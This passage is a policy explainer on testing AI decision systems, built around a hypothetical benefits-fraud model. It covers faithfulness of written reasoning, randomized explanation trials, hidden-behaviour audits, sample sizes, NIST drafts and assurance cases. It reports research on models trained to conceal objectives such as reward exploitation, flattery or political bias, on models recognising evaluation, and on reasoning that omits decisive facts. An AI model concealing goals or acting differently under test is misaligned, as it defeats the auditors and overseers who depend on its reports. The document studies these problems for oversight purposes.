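All 15 models recorded that decision less often when the clue came from retrieved material than when it came from the user's message, and less often when they had to infer it. The gap between user messages and retrieved material ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Instructing the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap in unacknowledged influence for seven models and widened it for four. For some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models acknowledged clues in the user's message less often. An AI monitor that read the reasoning and the answer ranked a tailored answer above an untailored one 71–73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

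A language model that reads benefit files works mostly from retrieved records. If it infers a claimant's nationality from a scanned letter and treats her more harshly, these results suggest that its written reasoning is especially likely to leave her nationality out. The agency would have to run its own test, because political preferences differ from fraud signals and neither Young nor Gema and colleagues tested the leading closed models. It should put the planted fact in the claim file instead of the prompt.

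Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test confuses an incomplete explanation with a false one, because no short text can report everything a network computed. For some models, more than half of the reasoning that failed the hint test passed another test, such as checking whether the answer changed when the whole text was replaced with three dots. Giving models more attempts also helped with some hints. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one small Gemma model had almost a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 tries. For hints hidden in formatting or metadata, extra attempts hardly helped.

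This is a fair defense of written reasoning as a partial record, but it doesn't help the claimant much. She gets one letter instead of 16, and if it leaves out the fact that decided her case, it doesn't give the principal reason. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that hint tests can overstate the problem, but they still treat completeness as one of four conditions for a faithful explanation. The others are that each step affects the answer, that the answer depends on the steps, and that the reasoning is sound.

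Barez and colleagues recommend continuing to use written reasoning for monitoring and communication, but testing it separately before relying on it as an explanation. Many developers skip those tests. The researchers used an AI model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought methods, and it classified 217 as depending on the written reasoning to accurately describe a model's computation, including 14 of the 35 medical papers.

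### Whether readers make better decisions

To test usefulness, researchers randomly assign people to see the AI's advice with or without an explanation and compare their decisions. They need to report results separately for correct and incorrect advice. An explanation that only makes people follow the AI more often will improve their decisions when the AI is right and harm them when it is wrong. If most of the advice is correct, the average will still show an improvement. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the advice was correct, which it lists as a limitation, so it can't show whether explanations helped people catch the AI's errors.

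*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomized trial, published in the medical journal JAMA, in which 457 hospital clinicians read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and estimated how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. Each clinician saw some advice from a standard model and some from a deliberately biased one. About half also saw an explanation, a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had relied on.

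| Advice | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are measured from an accuracy of 73.0% without AI. With the biased model, explanations improved accuracy by 2.3 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have had no effect or even done slight harm. Even at the top of that range, explanations would have recovered less than two-thirds of the loss.

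University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that rated pneumonia as likely whenever a patient was 80 or older. Its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant signs of age, such as low bone density, which gave clinicians a chance to notice the bias. But an accurate explanation could still fail, because a clinician had to recognize that bone density has nothing to do with pneumonia and then distrust the advice. This weakens the premise of the Cures Act exemption, that professionals won't rely primarily on a recommendation if they can review the basis for it. Heatmaps are crude explanations, though, and a sentence saying that the model relied on the patient's age might have worked better.

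Another study suggests that most of the benefit comes from the AI's prediction. According to the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with its prediction, then with a heatmap as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heatmap, but the second gain was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias.

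Explanations in fluent prose may be riskier than heatmaps. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model did not meaningfully improve people's average accuracy, but they made people rely more on the AI's predictions. Reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on correct ones. More persuasive explanations also made people take longer to decide. The paper cites a 2022 meta-analysis that likewise found that explanations often add nothing beyond the AI's prediction.

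*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (November 2026) reported a more favorable result. It measured appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when people saw one combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when they saw separate advice for each type of data. People showed no measurable loss in their ability to override bad advice. Explanations can therefore help, but the gains are small, and an agency shouldn't assume that its own explanations will produce them.

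Other information on the screen may also affect how much people rely on the AI. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the AI's explanations tended to report relying on it more, while people who used the underlying evidence tended to report relying on it less. This is only a correlation, and skeptical people may be more inclined to check the evidence. Still, the invented agency could easily show the bank record beside the reason "shared bank account" and test whether that helps.

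### What engineers and auditors can find

Engineers have a better chance of catching a fault than a clinician treating one patient, because they can look at explanations across thousands of cases and test their suspicions. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from hospital records. A closer look at the model showed that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor of imminent death. The prediction may have been accurate in that hospital, but it could fail wherever religious visits followed a different pattern.

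*Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M) for AI-powered clinical decision support systems* suggests that developers make this search systematic by comparing the factors that contributed most to correct predictions with those that contributed most to errors. If "new address" were the main factor in the fraud model's false alarms far more often than in its correct flags, engineers would have a good reason to look at flood victims and people who had fled violence.

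Finding a fault that a model conceals is harder. In 2025, Anthropic trained a language model to exploit flaws in the way its training scored answers, and to hide that objective. Four teams that didn't know the objective investigated the model, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). But the exercise covered only one model, and the teams couldn't repeat it once they knew the objective.

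Sheshadri and colleagues built a repeatable successor. They trained 56 versions of a Llama model to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or quietly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to disclose it. An AI agent then investigated each model with different tools and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. When the agent could only converse with the model, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which generated many unfinished texts for the model to complete, raised this to 58.0% without access to the model's internals.

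Tools that read or alter a model's internals had mixed results. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the versions that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on versions trained more strongly not to confess. One technique for making models more honest cut the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the models confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent followed false leads. In one case, sparse autoencoders raised the number of attempts in which the agent detected a hidden bias against AI regulation from one to eight out of 16, but two of the prompting tools raised it to 15.

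The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and a human expert might use the same tools better. The investigator often failed to use a good tool, or failed to interpret relevant evidence it had found. An official hiring an auditor therefore has a reason not to specify a particular interpretability tool, and could instead test whether the auditor finds a fault planted in a model.

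### A test for the invented fraud model

The hypothetical agency could require all of this through one score for the letters and one trial with investigators. The numbers below are invented, and a real agency would have to choose its own.

For the score, the agency takes 500 letters at random and tests the reasons in each against the model. Staff reset each factor in the claim to an ordinary value in turn, changing linked fields such as address and ZIP code together, and record how far the score falls. A letter passes if resetting each factor it names lowers the score at least as much as resetting any factor it omits. On the three-signal claim, resetting night filing lowers the score much less than resetting either of the other signals, so a letter naming those two passes, and a letter naming the address change and night filing fails.

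If 95% of the 500 letters pass, the margin of error is about two percentage points. When either of two factors would be enough to flag a claim, resetting only one changes nothing, so the test makes both look unimportant. To catch these cases, staff should also reset pairs of factors in a smaller sample. The agency should report how often resetting all the named factors would have cleared the claim, so that readers know how much of the decision the letters explain.

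Staff would then test the letters against a rule they added themselves. They would make a copy of the model that adds 20 points to every claim from one ZIP code, find the claims that only this rule pushes over the threshold, and count how many of the letters for those claims name the ZIP code. Staff know the correct reason for these claims, but the added rule is simpler than most patterns a model learns, so this test can't replace the first. The agency can also give the altered copy to its outside auditor without revealing the change.

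For the trial, 100 investigators each decide 40 closed claims whose true outcome the agency knows. Half of the claims are honest and half fraudulent, and the model flagged all of them. Each investigator sees the score alone for a randomly chosen half of the claims and the score with its explanation for the other half. The agency records how often investigators pursue honest claimants, how often they miss fraud and how long they spend on each claim.

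That gives 1,000 decisions on honest claims in each condition. If investigators who see no explanations pursue about 30% of honest claimants, the trial could reliably detect a change of about six percentage points. Detecting a change of two points would take more than 8,000 decisions in each condition. Since published gains are often that small, demanding proof of a benefit would be unrealistic. The agency could instead require the trial to rule out a rise of more than five points in the share of honest claimants pursued, and a similar rise in missed fraud.

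The agency should include a few extra files with scrambled explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* did this in ten cases, shuffling the factors and their contributions without telling the clinician. If investigators follow scrambled explanations as readily as real ones, the explanations are persuading them without informing them. The agency should tell investigators about the scrambling afterwards, and none of these files should affect a live claim.

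The trial may still overstate how useful the explanations are. Investigators who know they are being tested will probably read more carefully than they do in their normal work. If most flagged claims in that work are fraudulent, they will also have more reason to trust the model there than in a trial where half the flags are false. The agency could repeat a smaller version of the trial a few months after launch by adding closed claims to the normal queue without marking them.

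The two results can lead to different decisions. If the letters are accurate but the explanations lead investigators to pursue more honest people, claimants should still get their reasons, and investigators should work from the records without the explanations. If investigators do better with the explanations but the letters fail the accuracy test, the agency can't send those letters, because a claimant would spend her appeal disputing a fact that didn't affect the decision.

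## Deciding how much testing is enough

Even with accurate letters and well-informed investigators, the hypothetical fraud model may not be safe to use. The official who accepts the risk also needs to know how often it flags honest people, and a rule that the agency must "test the model adequately" doesn't specify how many claims to test. She needs a statement that a test could disprove, such as "the model flags at most 1% of legitimate claims". With 200,000 legitimate claims a year, this limit allows up to 2,000 wrong flags. Testing can't settle whether that is acceptable, because that is a policy decision she has to make.

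### From a percentage to a sample

Suppose the model wrongly flags exactly 1% of legitimate claims. Each legitimate claim then has a 99% chance of escaping a flag, and the chance that all of n randomly chosen claims escape is 0.99ⁿ. The agency wants that chance to be no more than 5%, so that a clean result would be surprising from a model this bad:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

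The agency therefore needs to test the model on 299 legitimate claims and find no wrong flags. If the true rate is above 1%, a clean result is even less likely. Here, 95% confidence means that a model that exceeds the limit will pass the test at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that a model that passes has a 95% chance of being within the limit. That chance also depends on how good the model was likely to be before the test.

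If the agency wants to allow one wrong flag, it has to add the chance of exactly one, which is n × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ because any of the n claims could be the one flagged. The total falls below 5% at 473 claims. Allowing two adds another term, and the answer becomes 628. In general, for a limit p and up to k wrong flags, the agency needs the smallest n for which:

Σ [ n! / (i! (n − i)!) ] × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k

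All of these tests protect equally well against a bad model, but they differ greatly in how often they pass a good one. The last column below shows the chance that a model with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would pass.

| Wrong flags allowed | Legitimate claims needed | Chance that a model with a 0.5% rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% |
| 17 | 2,550 | 90% |

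A requirement of "no wrong flags in 299 claims" takes relatively few claims to test, but this model would fail it nearly four times out of five. A vendor with a good model should prefer the test with 2,550 claims, and the agency should too if it doesn't want to reject good models by chance.

The agency has to choose a row before testing starts. Suppose its staff test 299 claims, find one wrong flag, extend the sample to 473, find another and extend it to 628. A model with a true rate of 1% would pass at one of these three sample sizes about 9% of the time, almost twice the risk the agency meant to accept. Statisticians have methods for testing in stages, and an agency that wants that option should write one into the plan.

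### Drawing the sample

The calculation assumes that the agency samples at random from all the legitimate claims the requirement covers. Nobody has a list of those, because the agency has never investigated most of the claims it pays. Claims from past investigations are a poor substitute. Investigators chose them because they looked suspicious, so the model would probably flag more of them than of ordinary claims. The agency therefore has to sample at random from all claims, investigate each one, and keep the legitimate ones. If 5% of claims are fraudulent, it would investigate about 315 to get 299 legitimate ones.

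Those 315 claims would include only about 16 frauds, too few to measure how much fraud the model misses. The agency needs a larger sample for that. It also needs a separate limit on missed fraud, because a model that never flagged anyone would meet the 1% limit.

Test questions for language models raise the same sampling problem. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second is more uncertain because its estimate depends on which questions the test happened to include, and two models can differ significantly on the first but not on the second. NIST found that running each question several times makes the estimate more precise. But running 299 claims through a language model ten times would show how consistent it is on those claims,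 not how it would treat 2,990 different people.

An overall error rate can also hide a much higher rate in one group. Suppose 4,000 of the 200,000 legitimate claimants have recently fled a flood or a violent home, and the model flags 30% of them but 0.4% of the rest. The total is 1,984 wrong flags, just under the limit of 2,000. A random sample of 299 legitimate claims would include about six from this group. If the official wants the 1% limit to apply to the group too, the agency needs to test at least 299 legitimate claims from that group alone.

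In the same example, if floods double the size of the group the next year, the model will wrongly flag about 3,170 people, or 1.6%, even though its code hasn't changed. The earlier test was correct, but the population has changed since then. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explained that any program's reliability figure applies to a particular environment, and that they knew of no way to convert it into a figure for a different one.

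Repairs raise a similar difficulty, because engineers may introduce a new fault when they fix the flood problem. Littlewood and Strigini argue that the only way to rule this out seems to be to run the repaired program for a long time without seeing a failure from the fix. A requirement should therefore state which model version and period of claims a result covers, and call for a fresh sample after the model is retrained or the mix of applicants changes markedly.

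### Failures too rare to test for

To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below a small limit, a tester needs a number of failure-free trials roughly equal to three divided by that limit. A limit of 1% requires about 300 claims, and a limit of one in 100,000 requires about 300,000, more than the invented agency receives in a year.

Test driving is an impractical way to show that automated cars cause no more deaths than human drivers. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organization RAND, uses the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as its benchmark. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require driving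 until about 96 deaths had occurred. If the cars were as safe as human drivers, the same fleet would need about 400 years to drive the necessary 8.8 billion miles. Injuries and minor crashes are more common, so a few million miles could provide useful evidence about them.

The 400-year estimate depends on the size of the fleet. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Jones (2025) called the figure "silly" and calculated that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The same fleet would cover 275 million miles in just over five months. This is a fair criticism of the estimate, but it doesn't answer the main argument, which is about proving safety before the public uses the cars, because putting 100,000 cars on the road is already a public launch. The miles also have to come from the same system,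 and a manufacturer that updates its software every few weeks might never collect enough on one version.

Aviation has a stricter target, usually quoted as less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini defend this as reasonable because, for one critical system in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, it means about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems. Testing can't show that software meets the target, because that would take about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years for one aircraft in constant flight. The official target avoids this problem by excluding software faults, which Littlewood and Strigini consider unreasonable where engineers express the other risks in numbers.

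Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. They calculated that testers running one copy would wait, on average, more than 1.1 million years to see a failure, and testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years. These figures assume that each input is equally likely to cause a failure, and testing takes longer if the risk varies during a mission.

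Both papers find diminishing returns in fixing each fault as it appears and projecting the improvement forward, because testers find the common faults first and the remaining ones are increasingly rare. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, increasing the total testing time almost twelvefold lengthened the average time between failures less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli projected the improvement in six experimental programs and found that removing the last bug that needed removing would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing.

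Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for slow systems that can be tested much faster than they operate. The fraud model qualifies, since a computer could score a year of claims in an afternoon. But they add that testers must also check whether each answer is correct. For the fraud model, this is the expensive part because it takes an investigator.

Testing is still useful for dangerous systems. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing while recognizing that it can hardly demonstrate extremely low failure rates. In a message that Jones quotes, Strigini adds that accident-free driving should increase whatever confidence engineers already had from other precautions, but that their final confidence depends heavily on their initial confidence. An official who needs a failure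 rate below one in several thousand should therefore either expect test results to be one part of a wider argument or change the system so that a failure does less harm. The invented agency could do the latter by continuing payments during investigations.

### What NIST's drafts ask for

NIST has published several drafts on AI testing since 2025. They are most useful for planning a test, but whoever writes the requirement still has to set the numbers in it.

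NIST's *Outline* (2025) proposes the structure of a general standard on TEVV, which NIST intends to hand to a private standards committee. It uses "evaluation" as the broad term for judging a system against defined criteria. Testing is one method of evaluation, and it follows a strictly specified, repeatable procedure. Verification checks whether the system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it meets the needs of its intended use. The fraud model could pass verification by keeping wrong flags below the contract's 1% limit, but fail validation because investigators get so many flags that honest claimants wait months.

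In the outline, NIST wants evaluators to report what they could and couldn't measure, how uncertain the results are, how far they generalize and how they are likely to change over time. It also wants assessors to have enough resources and independence. These demands are sensible, and an official could copy them into a requirement now. But NIST does not plan to prescribe particular methods, because it considers the field too unsettled. It also accepts that some characteristics of systems based on language models are probably impossible to establish with complete certainty.

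General-purpose models are the hardest to fit into this scheme. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025) says TEVV can provide strong guarantees but needs a deep understanding of the system, which evaluators often lack for such models. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) asked for separate, detailed guidance on advanced general-purpose AI. The forum represents the companies that build these models, so it has an interest in what the guidance says, but the request is reasonable because a test plan for a fraud score would be little help with a model that can write code, give medical advice and read a claim file.

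In August 2026, NIST published a method for designing an assessment, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), also known as NIST AI 200-2. In a TEVV-Athlon, evaluators put a system through a set of "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" related to whatever the organization wants to measure. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists its four stages, which might look like this for the invented agency:

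1. Articulate and organize: the agency decides that it wants to catch more fraud without delaying honest claimants.
2. Define and construct: it turns "delaying honest claimants" into a rate of wrong flags and a number of days, and designs a test for each.
3. Apply and measure: it runs the model on the sampled claims and conducts the trial with investigators.
4. Synthesize and interrogate: it asks what the results justify, and whether anything important went untested.

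The draft has no standard list of tests that every system must pass. Marks, a risk consultant, considers this a strength, having seen organizations become very good at proving they had completed an assessment without showing they had assessed the right risk. According to Marks, NIST also warns that a measure can stop being a good one when it becomes a target (Goodhart's law), and recommends combining several kinds of evaluation, including tests in real use.

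This flexibility makes it harder to write and enforce rules based on the framework. An agency could complete all four stages with a sample of 40 claims, and an auditor would find no figure in the framework to compare it with. A requirement that cites the TEVV-Athlon should therefore add the limit, the confidence level, the population of claims and the date the results expire. The definitions of testing, evaluation, verification and validation may also change, because NIST asked for comments on them, a year after seeking comments on the same terms in the outline. The comment period ended on October 6, 2026.

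Two other drafts deal with particular kinds of test. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from January 2026, explains how to use tests that a computer runs and scores, from choosing a benchmark to reporting the results. NIST recommends these tests mainly to organizations that are short of time, expertise or money, and acknowledges that they can't meet every objective. The invented agency could use such a test to check whether a language model extracts dates correctly from claim files, but not whether investigators use those dates well.

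NIST's November 2026 draft, SP 2400-801, is about uplift, the difference AI makes to how well people do a task. Evaluators usually measure uplift in a randomized trial that compares people working with and without the AI. The method suits dangerous tasks, such as a novice trying to make a weapon, because a model's exam score doesn't show whether a person could act on its advice. It also suits ordinary tasks, such as finding fraud.

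Uplift trials need many people. If 20% of novices can complete a task unaided, a trial needs about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40%, and about 290 in each group for a rise to 30%. A trial that finds "no significant uplift" may have been too small to detect it, so a requirement should specify the smallest increase that the trial must be able to detect. Policymakers also have to decide how much help is too much, because an uplift figure can't settle that. The draft is still open for comment, so an official can borrow ideas from it but shouldn't cite it as settled practice.

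### When a passing score misleads

A larger sample reduces the role of chance, but it can't fix a test that measures the wrong thing. Researchers at Princeton CITP, a technology policy center, argued in a 2026 comment to NIST that accuracy alone is not enough to describe how an AI system behaves. Three other problems can make the accuracy figure itself wrong.

M-25-21 allows an agency that can't see inside a vendor's model to test it by sending queries and observing the outputs. This is enough to estimate the rate of wrong flags, because the calculations above use only inputs and outputs, but it is much less likely to catch rare faults. If the model mishandles a pattern found in one claim in 10,000, a random sample of 299 claims has only about a 3% chance of including it. Someone who could inspect the code or training data might notice the cause directly. According to NIST, the developer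 understands the model but may not know how customers use it, while the customer knows the use but not the model.

A vendor that runs the model as an online service can also replace it after the test. The agency could use the service to score the same small set of claims every week. If the scores change, the agency should ask the vendor why and consider a new test. Unchanged scores are only weak evidence that nothing else about the service has changed.

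Test data can also leak into training. A fraud model trained on the agency's closed cases may have memorized the outcomes of the claims the agency uses to test it. Suppose its true rate of wrong flags is 3%. On 299 new claims, it would have about a one in 9,000 chance of making no wrong flags. If 269 of those claims had been in its training data and it got all of them right, the chance would rise to 40%.

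The simplest defense is to test on claims filed after the vendor finished training, and to keep those claims from the vendor. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST has taken a similar approach with its AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models on data reserved for the program. Even secret data becomes a less reliable test with repeated use, because a vendor that learns its score after every attempt can adjust the model until it passes. The agency should use a fresh sample for each formal test and limit how many attempts a vendor gets.

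The newest problem is that a model may recognize when it is being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, published in November 2026, reports that the model showed more signs of recognizing that it was being evaluated. Recognizing a test doesn't prove that a model behaves differently during it, but every calculation in this section assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in real use. If it doesn't, increasing the sample from 299 to 299,000 won't solve the problem.

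This could matter if the agency used a frontier model to read claim files, especially if the test files had invented names, tidy scans and no missing pages. It is not a concern for a simple fraud model that only adds up weighted inputs. The agency should make its test files as untidy as real ones. It should also draw a random sample of the model's live decisions, have investigators establish the truth about each claim, and compare the error rate with the one from the test. If the live rate is clearly higher, the official should rely on it while the agency finds out why.

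## Building an assurance case

The hypothetical benefits agency now has an error rate for its fraud model, a score for its letters and the results of a trial with investigators. The official who accepts the risk could read all three and still not know whether they justify using the model. An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. When the claim is about safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. British regulators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil rigs have relied on safety cases for decades, but US regulators have used them much less.

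### The parts of a case

Any assurance case needs these parts, shown here with examples from the invented agency:

- Claim: a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the model flags at most 1% of legitimate claims".
- Context: the conditions under which the claim should hold, including the model version, the applicants, the period and what happens to people the model flags.
- Evidence: test results, records, analysis and expert opinion.
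- Argument: the reasons for thinking that this evidence is enough to support this claim.
- Doubts: specific reasons why the claim might be false or the evidence might not support it. Engineers call these defeaters.

Agencies are most likely to leave the argument and the doubts out of an assurance case. A folder of test reports contains plenty of evidence, but readers have to work out for themselves what it proves.

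To build a case, the agency would go through these steps:

1. Write the main claim and its context, and set any numerical limits before seeing results.
2. List the ways the system could hurt someone, with help from people who handle claims and appeals as well as engineers.
3. Break the main claim into smaller ones, and explain why they would be enough if they were all true.
4. Attach evidence to each of the smallest claims, with its date and the model version.
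5. Give the case to people who did not write it, and ask them to find what is wrong with it.
6. Answer each doubt with new evidence, a change to the system or a narrower claim, and keep a record of the doubt either way.

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, software engineers at Carnegie Mellon University, distinguish three ways to attack an assurance case. A critic can rebut a claim with a counterexample, such as a group of honest people the model flags far too often. She can undermine the evidence, perhaps by showing that all the test data came from one regional office. Or she can undercut the argument by showing that the evidence, even if true, doesn't establish the claim. For example, an accurate letter doesn't help a claimant appeal if it arrives after the deadline. This last flaw is easy to miss because every document in the case may be correct.

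### An invented case with a gap

Suppose engineers have built version 3 of the model to try to fix its tendency to flag people who recently fled a flood or a violent home. The agency pauses claimants' payments while it investigates them. The main claim in the assurance case is that version 3 is safe enough to choose which claimants to investigate over the next 12 months. The official has decided that this requires four smaller claims to be true.

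| Smaller claim | Evidence | Main doubt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model flags at most 1% of legitimate claims | 11 wrong flags in a random sample of 2,550 legitimate claims, where the test plan allowed 17 | The mix of applicants may change | Supported for the current mix |
| The same limit holds for people who recently fled a flood or a violent home | No wrong flags among the 50 such claims in the sample | 50 claims are too few | Not supported |
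| At least 95% of honest people it flags get their money within 10 days | 197 of 200 did in a pilot | Investigators will have more work after the full launch | Supported if staffing keeps pace |
| At least 90% of letters give the true main reasons | 480 of 500 letters passed the accuracy test | The test may miss factors that matter only in combination | Supported, with that limit stated |

The second row doesn't show that the model meets the limit for this group, even though it has the best result of the four, with no mistakes in 50 claims. A model that wrongly flagged 3% of this group would still make no errors on 50 claims about 22% of the time. At 95% confidence, the result rules out only rates above about 6%. If the group has 4,000 legitimate claimants a year, the model could be wrongly flagging more than 230 of them, when the limit allows 40. The good overall result doesn't rule this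 out, because this group is only 2% of the sample.

The agency could test more claims from this group, or have caseworkers handle the group's claims without the model. The second option narrows the main claim but adds a new one, that the agency can recognize these people. It can probably match addresses to a flood zone, but a woman who has fled a violent home may have good reason not to tell a government office. The agency could also keep paying everyone during investigations. The official might then accept a higher rate, provided she changes the limit openly. Until the agency does one of these things, she would be signing a claim that the evidence doesn't support.

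### FDA and infusion pumps

The Food and Drug Administration has experience with this kind of case. An infusion pump delivers fluids such as drugs into a patient at a controlled rate. Manufacturers had reported software errors, failed alarms, dead batteries, and pumps that delivered too much or too little. Some manufacturers listed a problem's cause as unknown, but later analysis traced it to the design. The agency issued draft guidance in 2010 and published the final version, *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle*, in 2014. It still listed the document as final guidance in September 2026.

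In the guidance, FDA recommends that manufacturers submit a safety assurance case when they seek clearance for a new or modified pump. Manufacturers have to show that the pump is as safe and effective as one already legally on the market, and the case organizes their evidence. The recommendation isn't binding, so manufacturers can use another approach that satisfies the law.

Much of the advice comes from FDA's experience reviewing these cases, and several points would be useful in a requirement for AI. FDA wants manufacturers to justify the limits they chose as acceptable and to provide a separate argument, often called a confidence case, that their search for hazards was complete. It also suggests tracing each hazardous situation to at least one control that the manufacturer has tested in the final design. FDA's reviewers compare the arguments with data from pumps already in use, and the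 agency encourages manufacturers to do the same.

FDA also supplies tables of hazards and their possible causes, which include pets damaging a pump and users ignoring warnings that appear too often. Investigators at the invented agency could likewise ignore a caution that appears on every file. FDA could compile these tables because many pumps had already failed in known ways. The first agency to use a new kind of AI system has no such history, so its argument that it has found all the important hazards will be weaker.

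### Bills on automated vehicles

No federal law yet requires a safety case for automated vehicles, but two bills in Congress would. One is the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, which Representative Bob Latta introduced on February 5. As introduced, it would bar manufacturers from selling an automated driving system, or a vehicle equipped with one, without first developing a safety case. The case would have to provide "claims, supported by arguments and evidence" for the manufacturer's conclusion that the system "will not present an unreasonable risk of accidents, death, or injury".

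The manufacturer would have to describe the hardware and software, the conditions the system is designed for, the hazard analyses and the criteria used to judge performance. It would also have to explain how the vehicle meets a list of competencies, such as detecting pedestrians and recognizing conditions it is not designed for. The Transportation Department would have until September 30, 2027, to issue a standard requiring a case for each version of a driving system. The introduced text mistakenly refers to competencies "listed in paragraph (5)", which is about a report to Congress. The competencies are in paragraph (4).

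The other bill is the BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion transportation bill with a part on automated trucks and other commercial vehicles. It would not cover most robotaxis. An analysis by the law firm Sidley, *The BUILD America 250 Act*, says the bill defines a safety case in similar words, but the vehicle would have to provide an "equivalent or greater level of safety as" a human-driven commercial vehicle. This benchmark is clearer than "unreasonable risk", although manufacturers could still argue over whether to compare the system with an average driver or a careful one. Fatal crashes are also too rare for test driving alone to settle the comparison before launch.

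Manufacturers of commercial vehicles would certify their own compliance. Sidley notes that conventional vehicle standards set objective performance requirements, but that it is unclear how regulators would judge whether a safety case is adequate. Under the SELF DRIVE Act, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets vehicle safety standards, would receive a safety case only if it asked for one. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, objected to this when Congress considered a draft in January, according to Smart Cities Dive. Brooks (2026) warned in written testimony that the draft would allow deployment without "even minimal safety evaluation by federal authorities".

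Sidley explains that the main advantage of a safety case is the flexibility it gives manufacturers while the technology is developing rapidly. That is a good reason to let manufacturers choose their evidence, but not to make regulators ask to see it. The SELF DRIVE Act's list of contents for a safety case also leaves out evidence against the manufacturer's conclusion. An official who borrows the wording should add a duty to record such evidence.

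Neither bill is close to becoming law. Briceno (2026), in *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*, reported that a subcommittee advanced the SELF DRIVE Act by 12 votes to 11 on February 10. Representative Gus Bilirakis has since offered replacement text in an *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026), so anyone quoting the bill should specify the version. By June, the full committee had not reached a bipartisan agreement, according to Peters, Fischer and Little (2026), in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*. The House transportation committee passed the BUILD America 250 Act by 62 votes to 2 on May 22, but the full House had not passed it, despite the title of their article.

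That was still its status on November 18, when *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (Wilson, 2026) reported that Rick Larsen, the committee's likely next chair, did not plan to start from scratch. According to *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11* (Obando, 2026), Congress has extended existing transportation programs only until December 11. Both bills will lapse if they are not law when the current Congress ends in early January, though members can reintroduce them.

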